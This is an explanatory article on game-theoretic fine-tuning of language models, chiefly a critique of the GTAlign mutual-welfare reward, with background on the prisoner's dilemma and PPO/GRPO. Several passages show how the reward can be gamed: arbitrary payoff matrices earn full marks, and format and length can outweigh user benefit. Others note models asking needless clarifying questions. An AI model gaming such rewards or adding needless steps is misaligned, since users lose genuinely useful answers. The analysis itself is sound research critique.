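# Game-theoretic fine-tuning of language models for cooperative dialogue, and whether it produces mutual welfare

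## Games, payoffs and training by reward

A large language model is a program that continues text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from a large body of writing. Developers fine-tune a model by training it further, on much less material, to behave in a particular way, for instance as an assistant that answers questions. In game-theoretic fine-tuning, they base the aim of this training on game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, reward an assistant according to a score that combines its own welfare and its user's. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, train language-model agents to cooperate only with partners who cooperate in return.

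Both projects belong to a wider research effort to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) named this effort and set out a programme for it in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They thought the subject was neglected. By a rough keyword count, around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on games of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers.

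### Players, payoffs and equilibria

A game has players, who may be people, firms or programs, and each player has a set of possible actions. In a dialogue, an action can be a whole message. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing actions. In a game of one move it can be a single action, but in a longer game it must cover what to do after every possible sequence of earlier actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. In a two-player game, a payoff matrix is a table of both players' payoffs for every combination of their actions.

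A best response is the action (or strategy) that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. When each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Both might still gain by changing together, and the outcome need not be good for anyone.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no Pareto improvement is possible.

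In a zero-sum game, such as chess, the payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever one side gains the other loses. In a general-sum game the total can vary, and both sides may gain. Dafoe and colleagues classify games by the players' interests, from pure common interest, where whatever helps one player helps the other, through a broad middle of mixed motives to pure conflict. Pure conflict is rare. If two players have two actions each and only rank the four outcomes, 144 distinct games are possible, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Yet game-playing programs had their famous successes in chess, Go and two-player poker, which are all two-player zero-sum games and so offer no opportunity to learn cooperation.

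### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard example of mixed motives is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. Each player either cooperates or defects (acts selfishly). In the matrix below, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

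| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have conventional names: the temptation T = 5 for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R = 3 for mutual cooperation, the punishment P = 1 for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) sets out in its 2025 revision, any numbers make a prisoner's dilemma if

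$$T > R > P > S.$$

Many authors add the condition R ≥ ½(T + S) for repeated play, which with these numbers is 3 ≥ 2.5. It ensures that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating throughout.

Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise theirs from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Defecting also gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so neither needs to predict the other's choice to reach this result.

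Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, because each player's payoff would rise from 1 to 3. But the other three outcomes are all Pareto-efficient, including the two in which one player exploits the other, taking 5 and leaving them with nothing. The total payoff, however, is 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 for exploitation and 2 for mutual defection. Moving from exploitation to mutual cooperation therefore raises the total but is not a Pareto improvement, because the former exploiter loses 2. Higher total welfare and a Pareto improvement are separate claims, and evidence for the first need not support the second.

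In a social dilemma, each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest example. Unconditional cooperation is a poor remedy because, as Piche and colleagues note, rational partners will exploit it.

### Repetition and tit-for-tat

Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play their game a hundred times in a row, and the two did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented that this was no evidence about a single round, since repetition makes it a different game. When the game is repeated, a player can respond to a defection in later rounds.

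Suppose that after every round another follows with probability p, and that the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. Because tit-for-tat depends only on that last move, only three plans can be the best response to it. A player who always cooperates gets 3 + 3p + 3p² + …, which is 3/(1 − p). A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + p/(1 − p). A player who alternates, starting with defection, gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − p²).

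| Plan against tit-for-tat | p = 0.2 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.75 | 7.50 | **30.00** |
| Always defect | **5.25** | 6.50 | 14.00 |
| Alternate | 5.21 | **7.81** | 26.32 |

Steady cooperation does at least as well as constant defection once p reaches 1/2, and at least as well as alternation once p reaches 2/3. When p is 2/3 or higher, tit-for-tat is therefore a best response to itself, so two players who both use it cooperate in every round and neither gains by switching. They are as selfish as before, but they cooperate because defecting would lose them at least as many points in later rounds as the 2 extra points it brings now.

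The argument works only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they do know, a defection in that round can't be punished, so both defect. Since both will defect in the last round anyway, a defection in the round before it can't be punished either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People seldom play this way, and philosophers and economists still disagree about which assumptions about rationality the reasoning requires.

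Repetition makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at any value of p, because the first to cooperate would get 0 instead of 1 without changing the other's behaviour. A family of results known as the folk theorem shows that the repeated game has an equilibrium for every frequency of mutual cooperation, from never to always. Knowing that two trained agents have reached an equilibrium therefore reveals very little about how well they do.

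Tit-for-tat became famous in the early 1980s, when Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. It won that tournament and a second one, whose 63 entrants had all seen the first results. Axelrod credited its success to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, and its behaviour is easy to read. Researchers have since become less enthusiastic. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, re-analysed data from the first tournament and found that the success of tit-for-tat depended on the tournament's design, the criterion of success and the particular payoffs. The strategy also handles mistakes badly. After one mistaken defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 that steady cooperation would bring. The broader idea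 of conditional cooperation has lasted, in which players cooperate with those who cooperate and withdraw cooperation from those who do not.

### Training by example and by reward

Fine-tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. People or a stronger model write good answers to a set of prompts. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that make each of these answers more likely. The model learns by imitation, and the procedure never compares a good answer with a better one.

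Reinforcement learning makes that comparison. The model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each a number (the reward), and the program changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become likelier and low-scoring ones less likely. Then the changed model writes new answers and the cycle repeats. The basic formula for the direction of the change, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give it, is

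$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \hat A\right].$$

Here π(a | s) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in situation s. For a language model, an action is writing a particular continuation of the text so far. The gradient ∇ gives the change in the weights that would make the action more likely, and the multiplier sets how large a change to make and whether to make that change or its opposite. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over many samples.

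 is an estimate of the advantage: how much better an action turned out than the agent's average from the same position. Formally it is Q − V, where Q is the expected payoff after the action and V the expected payoff before the agent has chosen. The subtraction is needed because raw scores mislead. A score of 7 is excellent on a prompt where the model usually gets 4, and poor where it usually gets 9.

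Schulman and colleagues proposed proximal policy optimization (PPO), which estimates V with a second learned function and reuses each batch of samples for several updates. To keep the updates small, PPO removes any incentive to move an action's probability from its old value by more than a set proportion, typically 20%.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. GRPO does not use the second network. Instead, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and their average score serves as the baseline. An answer has a positive advantage if it scores above the baseline and a negative one if it scores below.

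Suppose four answers score 8, 6, 6 and 4. The average is 6, so the differences from it are +2, 0, 0 and −2. The standard version divides these by the spread of the group's scores to get each answer's advantage. Training then pushes the model towards the first answer and away from the last. If all four had scored 6, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes this weakness for problems that a model always or never solves. Similarly, when every game in a group ends in the same mutual defection, the scores are all equal, so the model can't learn from them that cooperation would have scored higher.

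In a conversation, each turn creates a new prompt, and generating a new group of responses for every turn soon takes too much computation. Piche and colleagues instead run several complete games from the same random starting conditions and compare each game's result with the average of the others, so that differences in score reflect what the agents did rather than the starting conditions.

The source of the reward matters as much as the algorithm. A fixed rule can check the answer to a mathematics problem or count the coins an agent has won. No such rule exists for the helpfulness of advice, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. Zhu and colleagues train a 3-billion-parameter model using a 32-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-32B. The judge's errors become part of the objective, so if it overrates a certain style, training will produce more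 of that style.

Some of the models in this literature are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before their final answer. DeepSeek trained an early one, R1-Zero, without human-written reasoning to imitate. According to a later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), fixed rules set the reward by checking whether the answer was right and whether the output had the required format. The resulting text was hard to read and mixed languages, so the developers alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning for the full model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). These rewards do not measure whether the written steps state what determined the answer, which matters once a model's reasoning includes a payoff matrix.

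### Three places where a game enters training

Researchers speak of "games" in fine-tuning for three quite different arrangements.

The players may be an assistant and its user. In GTAlign, the user chooses between a vague and a detailed question, and the assistant chooses whether to answer directly, ask for clarification, or answer and add a question that extends the conversation. The choice of payoffs is contestable. Dafoe and colleagues hold that an assistant and its human have pure common interest when alignment succeeds, meaning that the assistant has the preferences the human intends. On that view, the two face no social dilemma. A conflict arises when researchers give the assistant a payoff of its own, such as one that penalizes it for using computation, and its severity depends on the payoff values they choose.

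The players may also be two model agents, each pursuing its own payoff. Piche and colleagues have agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and divide items of differing value. In one game, the agents exchange messages before dividing the items. The rules of the game fix the payoffs, so no judge is needed. Dafoe and colleagues call this kind of problem "horizontal" because the agents may act for different people whose preferences all count, whereas an assistant's relation to the person it serves is "vertical". Training often uses self-play, in which a model plays with current or earlier copies of itself. Each copy still has its own payoff and can help or exploit the other.

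In the remaining arrangement, two versions of a model compete for a judge's approval. Both answer the same prompt separately, the judge picks the better answer, and each version's payoff is its probability of winning. If one version wins 60% of the time, the other wins 40%. Because the payoffs always sum to 1, the game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. Its equilibrium is a model that no rival version beats more than half the time. The versions do not talk to each other, and neither can gain from the other's success. The person who wrote the prompt is not a player, and their interests count only as far as the judge's preferences reflect them. Only the games between assistant and user and between two agents include a dialogue partner whose welfare is at stake, so even an exact equilibrium between versions does not by itself show that training produces mutual welfare.

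## Mutual welfare as a reward for an assistant

Zhu and colleagues argue in their GTAlign paper that raising a model's reward does not always serve the user, as developers tend to assume it does. Trained models ask for clarification of clear requests and write long reasoning for people who wanted a short reply. In GTAlign, the model must write out a payoff matrix before it answers, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for the joint welfare of model and user. The model makes up the payoffs in the matrix itself, while a judge and some fixed rules separately produce the reward.

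### A payoff matrix before each answer

Each output has four blocks. If a user asks, "Who won the final?", the model begins the first block with a rationale of two to five sentences on how each possible reply would affect both sides, for instance through the risk of a wrong answer, the user's time or the computation required. It also labels the question as clear or vague.

The second block holds the payoff matrix. The user's question can be clear or vague, and the model can answer directly, ask a clarifying question, or do both, which gives six cells. In each cell the model writes one number for the user and one for itself, roughly between −5 and 5, with negative numbers for losses. In the third block it analyses the matrix and picks a cell. The fourth block contains the response, which in this case might be "Which sport, and which year?"

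The rule for picking a cell differs between the paper's main text and its training prompt. In the text, Zhu and colleagues define the best cell as the one with the highest geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two payoffs. In the prompt, they tell the model to list the Pareto-efficient cells and pick the one with the highest sum, breaking ties in the user's favor. The geometric mean could not work on the prompt's scale, which includes negative payoffs. Two payoffs of −4 have a product of 16, so their geometric mean would be 4, the same as for two payoffs of +4.

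The text and the prompt also define the rows differently. In the text, "vague" and "detailed" are moves the user might make next, while in the prompt they describe the question the user has just asked. Under the prompt's definition, this is hardly a game, since the user has already moved and the model only has to find a good reply to a known question. The model doesn't have to work out best responses or look for a Nash equilibrium under either definition.

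### Imitation, then reinforcement

Zhu and colleagues train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. They start with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic examples that two larger models write in pieces. Qwen3-32B writes the rationale, the analysis and the response. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers found better at producing well-structured matrices, writes the matrix. The models write each piece based on the earlier ones. For every question, the researchers generate nine complete examples, score them all for joint welfare and keep the best, so the model learns to imitate high-scoring answers before reinforcement learning begins.

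The questions come from four collections: 1,000 writing tasks drawn from articles on the website Medium, 2,000 mathematics problems from the hardest level of their collection, 3,000 factual questions from Ambig-QA (some of them ambiguous), and 3,000 prompts from WildGuard, a safety collection of harmful and harmless requests. The researchers hold back a tenth of each for testing.

The second stage is 150 steps of PPO in batches of 512. The model writes its four blocks, Qwen3-32B judges them, and a program turns the judgements into a reward. Judging takes a lot of compute. Zhu and colleagues used four GPUs to train the small model and another four to run the judge. They have released five trained models, one for each collection and one for the full mixture.

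The model receives a question, writes one output and gets one score, which depends on that output alone. No user takes part, so there is no next move by the user, although the matrix in the paper's text has to account for one.

### The two welfare scores

The reward has three formulas:

$$U = 0.5\,Q + 0.2\,\ell_U + 0.3\,r$$

$$L = 0.4\,Q + 0.2\,\ell_L + 0.2\,f + 0.2\,m$$

$$W = \sqrt{UL}$$

U is the user's welfare, L is the model's welfare, and W is the joint score. Both U and L include Q, the quality of the answer. U also includes a length score ℓ_U and a latency score r, which falls when long reasoning keeps the user waiting. L also includes a separate length score ℓ_L, a format score f for producing the four blocks correctly, and a score m for the quality of the payoff matrix.

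The measure of quality depends on the collection. For mathematics, the judge checks the final answer against the known solution. A good response to an ambiguous factual question asks for clarification or covers several readings, while a good response to an unambiguous one simply answers it. A response to a writing task gets the higher of two marks, one for overlap in wording with the original article and the other the judge's mark, which also gives credit for a thoughtful clarifying question.

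For harmful requests, Zhu and colleagues describe a score of 0.5 for a plain refusal and 1 for a refusal that redirects the user to something safe. The judge prompt in their appendix reverses these scores, although it also calls redirection preferable. Either way, the score counts toward the user's welfare, so a person who wants help with a crime is scored as better off when the model declines. This is sensible to train for, but it means U no longer measures what the user wants.

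The user's length score rewards responses of 100 to 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while the model's length score rewards responses of 500 to 1,500. A 300-token response falls only in the user's range, and a 700-token response falls in both. The paper treats the model's length score as a measure of cost, but a score meant to save computation would be unlikely to favour longer responses than the user's score does.

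The matrix score depends on whether the judge finds that the model solved its matrix correctly and on whether the user's payoff in a cell differs from the model's. Zhu and colleagues added the second check because the model sometimes wrote equal payoffs in every cell, which made the analysis trivial. But a game of pure common interest has equal payoffs in every cell, and Dafoe and colleagues regard common interest as the mark of a well-aligned assistant. The model can pass the check without inventing a conflict, for example by writing 3.0 and 3.1, but the check still lowers the score of a matrix with equal payoffs, which is the simplest way to show that there is no conflict.

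Neither check compares the payoffs in the matrix with U and L. A model can earn full marks for a matrix of arbitrary numbers, as long as the numbers differ and the model solves the matrix correctly.

Some extreme cases show what the formulas reward. Assume that every component ranges from 0 to 1 and that the first three answers have a length that suits both parties.

| Answer | U | L | W |
|---|---|---|---|
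| Correct, quick, no payoff matrix | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| Correct, slow, with a well-solved matrix | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| Wrong, quick, with a well-solved matrix | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Correct, but zero on everything else | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

In the second row, the model reasons for so long that the user loses the whole latency score. The user is worse off than in the first row, but the joint score is higher. The sum and the minimum of U and L would rank these two answers the same way, so the higher score comes from what L contains rather than from how the formula combines it with U. The cases in the last two rows are less likely, but they show that good presentation can outweigh a correct answer.

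Zhu and colleagues fixed the weights before training and defend them as heuristics that earlier research supports. They also shifted each weight by 0.1 and measured Pareto coverage, the share of answers that reach the best combinations of U and L that any of the compared models achieved. Coverage was 58.2% with the chosen weights and between 52.1% and 59.0% with the alternatives, which they call a stable plateau.

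Two sets of user weights appear twice among these alternatives, with different results. Weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 gave 59.0% and 56.9%, and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gave 55.8% and 58.7%. If identical settings can differ by almost three points, most of the differences in the comparison could be noise. The reward may well be insensitive to small changes in the weights, but coverage is a function of U and L, so it doesn't measure whether the weights match what users value.

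### Product, sum and minimum

There are several reasonable ways to combine two welfare scores into one. The table compares three measures on three invented answers to the same question. One is half the sum, which ranks answers exactly as the sum does and stays on the same scale as the other two.

| Answer | U | L | Half the sum | Square root of product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | **0.65** | 0.60 | 0.40 |
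| B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.63 | **0.62** | 0.55 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.60** |

A different outcome scores highest on each measure. The sum does not depend on how the two parties share the total, while the minimum depends only on the welfare of whoever is worse off. The square root of the product lies between them, since it increases with the total but decreases as the split becomes less equal.

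The size of that markdown follows from the slope of the formula. A small gain for the user raises W by ½√(L/U) per unit, and a small gain for the model raises it by ½√(U/L) per unit. At answer A, a gain for the model raises W 2.25 times as much as an equal gain for the user. A model that already serves its user well therefore raises W more by improving its own score, for instance through better formatting, than by improving the user's score by the same amount.

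In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues set three conditions for a joint score. It must treat the two parties alike, it must rise when one party gains and the other does not lose, and it must be zero if either party's welfare is zero. They then place the candidates in a single family of functions, here with equal weights for the two parties:

$$W_\rho(U,L) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}U^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

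The number ρ controls how easily one party's gain can make up for the other's loss. At ρ = 1, the formula is the plain average of U and L. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches √(UL), a case of the Cobb–Douglas function. As ρ approaches −∞, the formula approaches the smaller of U and L, a standard associated with the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst off.

The zero condition excludes every positive ρ. This rules out the average, and with it the sum, because the average would still be 0.5 when one party has 1 and the other has nothing. The minimum fails the second condition because a gain for the better-off party leaves it unchanged. The three conditions do not single out the geometric mean, √(UL), although Zhu and colleagues conclude that it is the one function that balances their requirements. At ρ = −1, the formula becomes the harmonic mean, 2UL/(U + L), which also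 treats both parties alike, rises with either score as long as both are positive, and is zero if either is zero.

The zero condition, which Zhu and colleagues present as a safeguard against neglect of the user, also protects the user less than it seems to. U is a weighted sum, so it reaches zero only when the answer is worthless, its length is unsuitable and the reasoning before it is too long. If a wrong answer has a suitable length and follows short reasoning, U is still 0.5.

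When the two scores are close, the choice between product and sum hardly matters. With U = 0.6 and L = 0.8, half the sum is 0.70 and the square root of the product is 0.69. The reward then behaves much like a single weighted average of answer quality (45%), length (20%), latency (15%), format (10%) and matrix quality (10%).

### The example game

Zhu and colleagues explain why an assistant needs such a reward with an example matrix. The first number in each cell is the user's payoff and the second the model's. (The published table has "detailed question" over its first column, a misprint for "direct answer".)

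| | Direct answer | Answer plus question | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vague question** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Detailed question** | 0, 1 | 3, 3 | 2, 1 |

Suppose first that each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. The model's best response to a vague question is a direct answer (1 instead of 0), and its best response to a detailed question is an answer plus a question (3 instead of 1). The user's best response is a vague question if the model gives a direct answer (1 instead of 0) or an answer plus a question (4 instead of 3). The user prefers to give details only if the model asks a clarifying question (2 instead of 1).

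The vague question and the direct answer are the only pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so the cell (1, 1) is the only pure equilibrium, meaning one in which neither player chooses at random. Allowing random choices adds no other equilibria, because the clarifying question is never the model's best response, and once it is ruled out, the vague question is better for the user whatever else the model does.

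At (3, 3), only the user can gain by switching. A vague question would raise the user's payoff from 3 to 4 and leave the model with 0, while either of the model's other replies would cut its own payoff from 3 to 1. The user also has no move that is best whatever the model does. Zhu and colleagues call the game a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which "each player has an incentive to defect", because its equilibrium is worse for both players than (3, 3). But in a prisoner's dilemma, both players would gain by defecting, whatever the other does.

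Its outcome also depends on who moves first. Suppose the model commits itself to a type of reply and the user then responds selfishly.

| Model's first move | User's selfish reply | Payoffs | Sum | Square root of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Vague question | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Answer plus question | Vague question | 4, 0 | **4** | 0.00 |
| Clarifying question | Detailed question | 2, 1 | 3 | **1.41** |

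The clarifying question now gives the highest joint score. It is a Pareto improvement on the equilibrium at (1, 1), since the user gains 1 and the model loses nothing. This is the best argument in the example for teaching an assistant to ask, but it depends on scoring moves by the product of the two payoffs. The training prompt's instruction is to maximise the sum, which would make the answer plus a question the best first move, with 4 for the user and 0 for the model.

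In most conversations with an assistant, however, the user moves first. If the user expects the model to maximize its own payoff, they can predict that a vague question will get a direct answer, for a user payoff of 1, and that a detailed question will get an answer plus a question, for a user payoff of 3. A selfish user will therefore give the details, and the two will reach (3, 3) without any reward for joint welfare.

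The "ideal" conversation Zhu and colleagues describe ends the same way. The model asks for clarification, the user supplies the details, and the model then gives the fuller answer. By then the user has already made the effort and can't take it back.

The model learns to pick the best of the six cells, which here is (3, 3) by sum, product or minimum, and to play its own action from that cell. It does not learn any of the reasoning above. Finding an equilibrium would require checking, at each cell, whether either player would rather switch actions. The model instead picks a cell as a planner choosing for both players would, although it controls only its own action. If it always answers and adds a question, a selfish user's best response is to stay vague, which leads to (4, 0), where the geometric mean is zero.

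Planning of this kind works well if users are cooperative, or if a detailed question has already arrived. It could also work over many rounds. Suppose the model gives fuller answers until the user asks a vague question, and gives only direct answers after that. A user who keeps asking detailed questions gets a payoff of 3 in every round, while one who turns vague gets 4 once and 1 from then on. Staying detailed is at least as good for the user if the chance of another round is one third or more. This would be conditional cooperation, but a model rewarded for one response to one question has no opportunity to learn it.

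Zhu and colleagues say on their code page that the method encourages "rational, cooperative, and transparent" decisions. In game theory, a rational player chooses a best response. Here, "rational" can only mean that the model picks the option it estimates has the highest joint score.

### Whose welfare the score measures

The example gives the model a payoff of 0 when a user asks a vague question and receives a full answer with a follow-up. It's hard to say what the model has lost. The formula for L doesn't help much, since none of its terms refers to anything that could go well or badly for the model. It rewards a good answer, a certain length, the four blocks in the right order and a correctly solved matrix. These are properties the designers want the output to have, though Zhu and colleagues describe them as "desiderata from the model's perspective".

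Elsewhere, "model welfare" refers to the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. GTAlign does not claim that they do, and its results have no bearing on that question. The meaning of the model's payoff also varies. When Zhu and colleagues discuss how to adapt the matrix to a pricing policy, the payoff represents the costs and revenue of the company that provides the model.

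If U and L belonged to two people, fairness would be a moral reason to prefer answer C to answer A, in which one person does well at the other's expense. In GTAlign, the same choice lowers the user's welfare by 0.3 to improve the length, format or matrix of the output. A developer may have good engineering reasons to want a fixed format, but the user is the only party in the formula with welfare to protect.

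The two scores also overlap, because both include answer quality. If answer quality rises by 0.2 and nothing else changes, U rises by 0.10 and L by 0.08. This counts as a Pareto improvement for the two "parties", although the only change is that the user got a better answer.

Zhu and colleagues changed the last words of their preprint's title from "Mutual Welfare" to "Social Welfare" between the first version, on 10 October 2025, and the third, on 3 November. Their page of released models still has the old title, and the joint score in the current version still has the subscript "mutual". Neither term fits the formula well. "Mutual" implies two beneficiaries, but the formula has only one. "Social welfare" usually covers everyone a decision affects, but this score includes other people only through the safety questions, where protecting them counts as the user's welfare.

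W can therefore rise because the answer is better, the matrix is tidier or the response is long enough to satisfy L. Only U indicates whether the user has benefited, and only to the extent that the judge's marks and the chosen weights reflect what users care about.

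## What the tests of the mutual-welfare reward show

Zhu and colleagues compared GTAlign with three other versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model, each trained on a different reward: the user's welfare U alone, the model's welfare L alone, or the average of U and L. The comparison with the U-only model matters most, because a developer who cares about users could simply reward U.

The tests used the held-back tenth of each training collection (mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and safety) and three outside collections: 272 problems from Minerva-Math, 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, and 1,060 questions from Ambig-CoQA, some of them ambiguous, asked in conversations about a text.

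### The headline gains

GTAlign's joint welfare was higher than that of the best competing 3-billion-parameter model by an average of 7.2% on the four training domains and 10.5% on the outside sets. Its answer quality was higher by an average of 4.9% on the training domains and 7.4% on the outside sets. These averages are of GTAlign's percentage lead on each set over the competing model that did best on that set.

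| Test set | Joint welfare, GTAlign | Joint welfare, best rival | Answer quality, GTAlign | Answer quality, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | **0.500** | 0.438 | **0.498** | 0.455 |
| Writing | **0.590** | 0.558 | **0.762** | 0.725 |
| Ambiguous questions | **0.731** | 0.701 | **0.923** | 0.910 |
| Safety | **0.714** | 0.682 | **0.980** | 0.947 |
| Minerva-Math | **0.454** | 0.416 | **0.365** | 0.360 |
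| AdvBench | **0.769** | 0.649 | **0.496** | 0.404 |
| Ambig-CoQA | **0.668** | 0.643 | 0.816 | **0.831** |

GTAlign gives the best answers on all four training domains, and its output is fairly short. Including reasoning, it averages 1,638 tokens on mathematics and 1,380 on ambiguous questions, fewer than any other model compared. On writing and safety, only the untrained model and the user-only model produce shorter output. On average, GTAlign's answer score per token is 21.5% higher than the best competing model's.

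The gain in answer quality on the outside sets comes almost entirely from AdvBench. On Minerva-Math, GTAlign's lead is one or two problems out of 272, and on Ambig-CoQA the user-only model gave better answers than GTAlign.

The AdvBench score is also hard to interpret. GTAlign scored 0.980 on the safety questions from its own training collection but only 0.496 on AdvBench. It more likely redirected nearly every user safely than failed on half the requests. The published judge prompt, with its reversed scores, gives a safe redirection only 0.5, so either behavior could produce this score. But the joint welfare was 0.769, and if the answers were really worth only 0.496, the formulas would allow at most 0.77 even with full marks for everything else. Under that prompt, more plain refusals would raise the score, so the 7.4% average is a poor guide to quality.

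The judge also classified how the models behaved on the safety questions and the ambiguous ones.

| Model | Harmful request: offers a safe alternative | Harmless request: helpful | Clear question: helpful | Ambiguous question: handled well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.9% | 18.9% | 14.0% | 4.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 24.3% | 85.1% | 89.3% | 21.3% |
| User-only reward | 63.8% | **99.3%** | **92.0%** | 90.7% |
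| Model-only reward | 96.7% | 95.3% | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Average of the two | 91.4% | 97.3% | 90.0% | 92.3% |
| GTAlign | **98.0%** | 96.6% | **92.0%** | **94.0%** |

Overall, GTAlign was right on 97.3% of the safety questions and 93.0% of the questions from the ambiguity collection. Its clearest advantage over the user-only model was in offering safe alternatives to harmful requests. The user-only model was only about three points behind on ambiguous questions, the problem the example game was meant to illustrate, so a reward that leaves out the model's own welfare can evidently teach it when to ask for clarification.

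Zhu and colleagues also conclude that targeted training matters more than size, because GTAlign outperforms Qwen3-32B, a model ten times larger. But Qwen3-32B did better on mathematics, scoring 0.593 to GTAlign's 0.498. Qwen3-32B's safety results are inconsistent, with an average answer score of 0.757 but an accuracy of only 17.7%. The judge rated just 30% of its replies to harmless requests as helpful. That figure is hard to believe, because the researchers consider the same model good enough to use as the judge.

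### Whether the user gains

Zhu and colleagues report U and L separately, so it is possible to check whether both parties benefit.

| | Mathematics | Writing | Ambiguous questions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User welfare U** | | | | |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.223 | 0.290 | 0.236 | 0.515 |
| User-only reward | 0.378 | **0.472** | **0.735** | **0.751** |
| Average of the two | 0.292 | 0.397 | 0.618 | 0.620 |
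| GTAlign | **0.417** | 0.465 | 0.656 | 0.622 |
| **Model welfare L** | | | | |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.317 | 0.522 | 0.263 | 0.462 |
| User-only reward | 0.519 | 0.664 | 0.500 | 0.442 |
| Average of the two | 0.626 | **0.780** | 0.798 | 0.804 |
| GTAlign | 0.611 | 0.753 | **0.816** | **0.824** |

GTAlign has higher averages for both U and L than the model with only supervised fine-tuning on every set, which is a Pareto improvement in these scores. Compared with the user-only model, it scores higher on both only in mathematics. On the other three sets, L is higher, but U is slightly lower in writing, 11% lower on ambiguous questions and 17% lower on safety. Averaged over the four sets, user welfare is 0.540 under the joint reward and 0.584 under the user-only reward.

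The case for mutual benefit therefore depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. Users do better than they would with no reinforcement learning, but by the paper's measure they mostly do worse than if the developer had rewarded their welfare directly.

The result for mathematics is surprising because the user-only model was trained to maximise U and still scored lower on U than GTAlign. Similarly, GTAlign has a higher L on safety than the model trained on L alone (0.824 to 0.771). On all four sets, it also has a higher average of U and L than the model trained on that average (0.514 to 0.459 on mathematics, for example).

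A model that reached the maximum of its own objective could not lose to GTAlign in this way. Either the square-root reward is easier to learn from, which would be a point in its favour, or some runs happened to go better than others. Zhu and colleagues report no repeated runs or margins of error for these comparisons, so either explanation is possible. The results don't establish that the fairness of the geometric mean caused GTAlign's better results.

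The values of U also warrant some caution because they do not follow from the published formula. Answer quality makes up half of U, so the model trained on L alone, which scored 0.704 for its writing answers, should get 0.352 from answer quality alone. Its reported U is only 0.261. Either another component can be negative, or the two figures come from different scoring procedures.

On ambiguous questions, GTAlign gives better answers than the user-only model, uses about 700 tokens of reasoning instead of 910, and writes slightly shorter responses. It should therefore have the higher U, but its U is 0.079 lower. This may be because the user-only model rarely produces the right tags. If the program finds reasoning by its tags, it would count no reasoning in outputs without them and give those outputs full marks for speed. If this guess is correct, the table understates how well users do under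 GTAlign.

Another problem is that U is higher for the model that offers a safe alternative to 64% of harmful requests than for the one that does so for 98%, even though a developer would surely prefer the safer model.

### How much of the gain is format

The joint score includes points that the user-only model wasn't trained to earn. A fifth of L depends on writing the four required blocks correctly. GTAlign did this nearly every time, while the user-only model did it in only 7.5% of its outputs on ambiguous questions.

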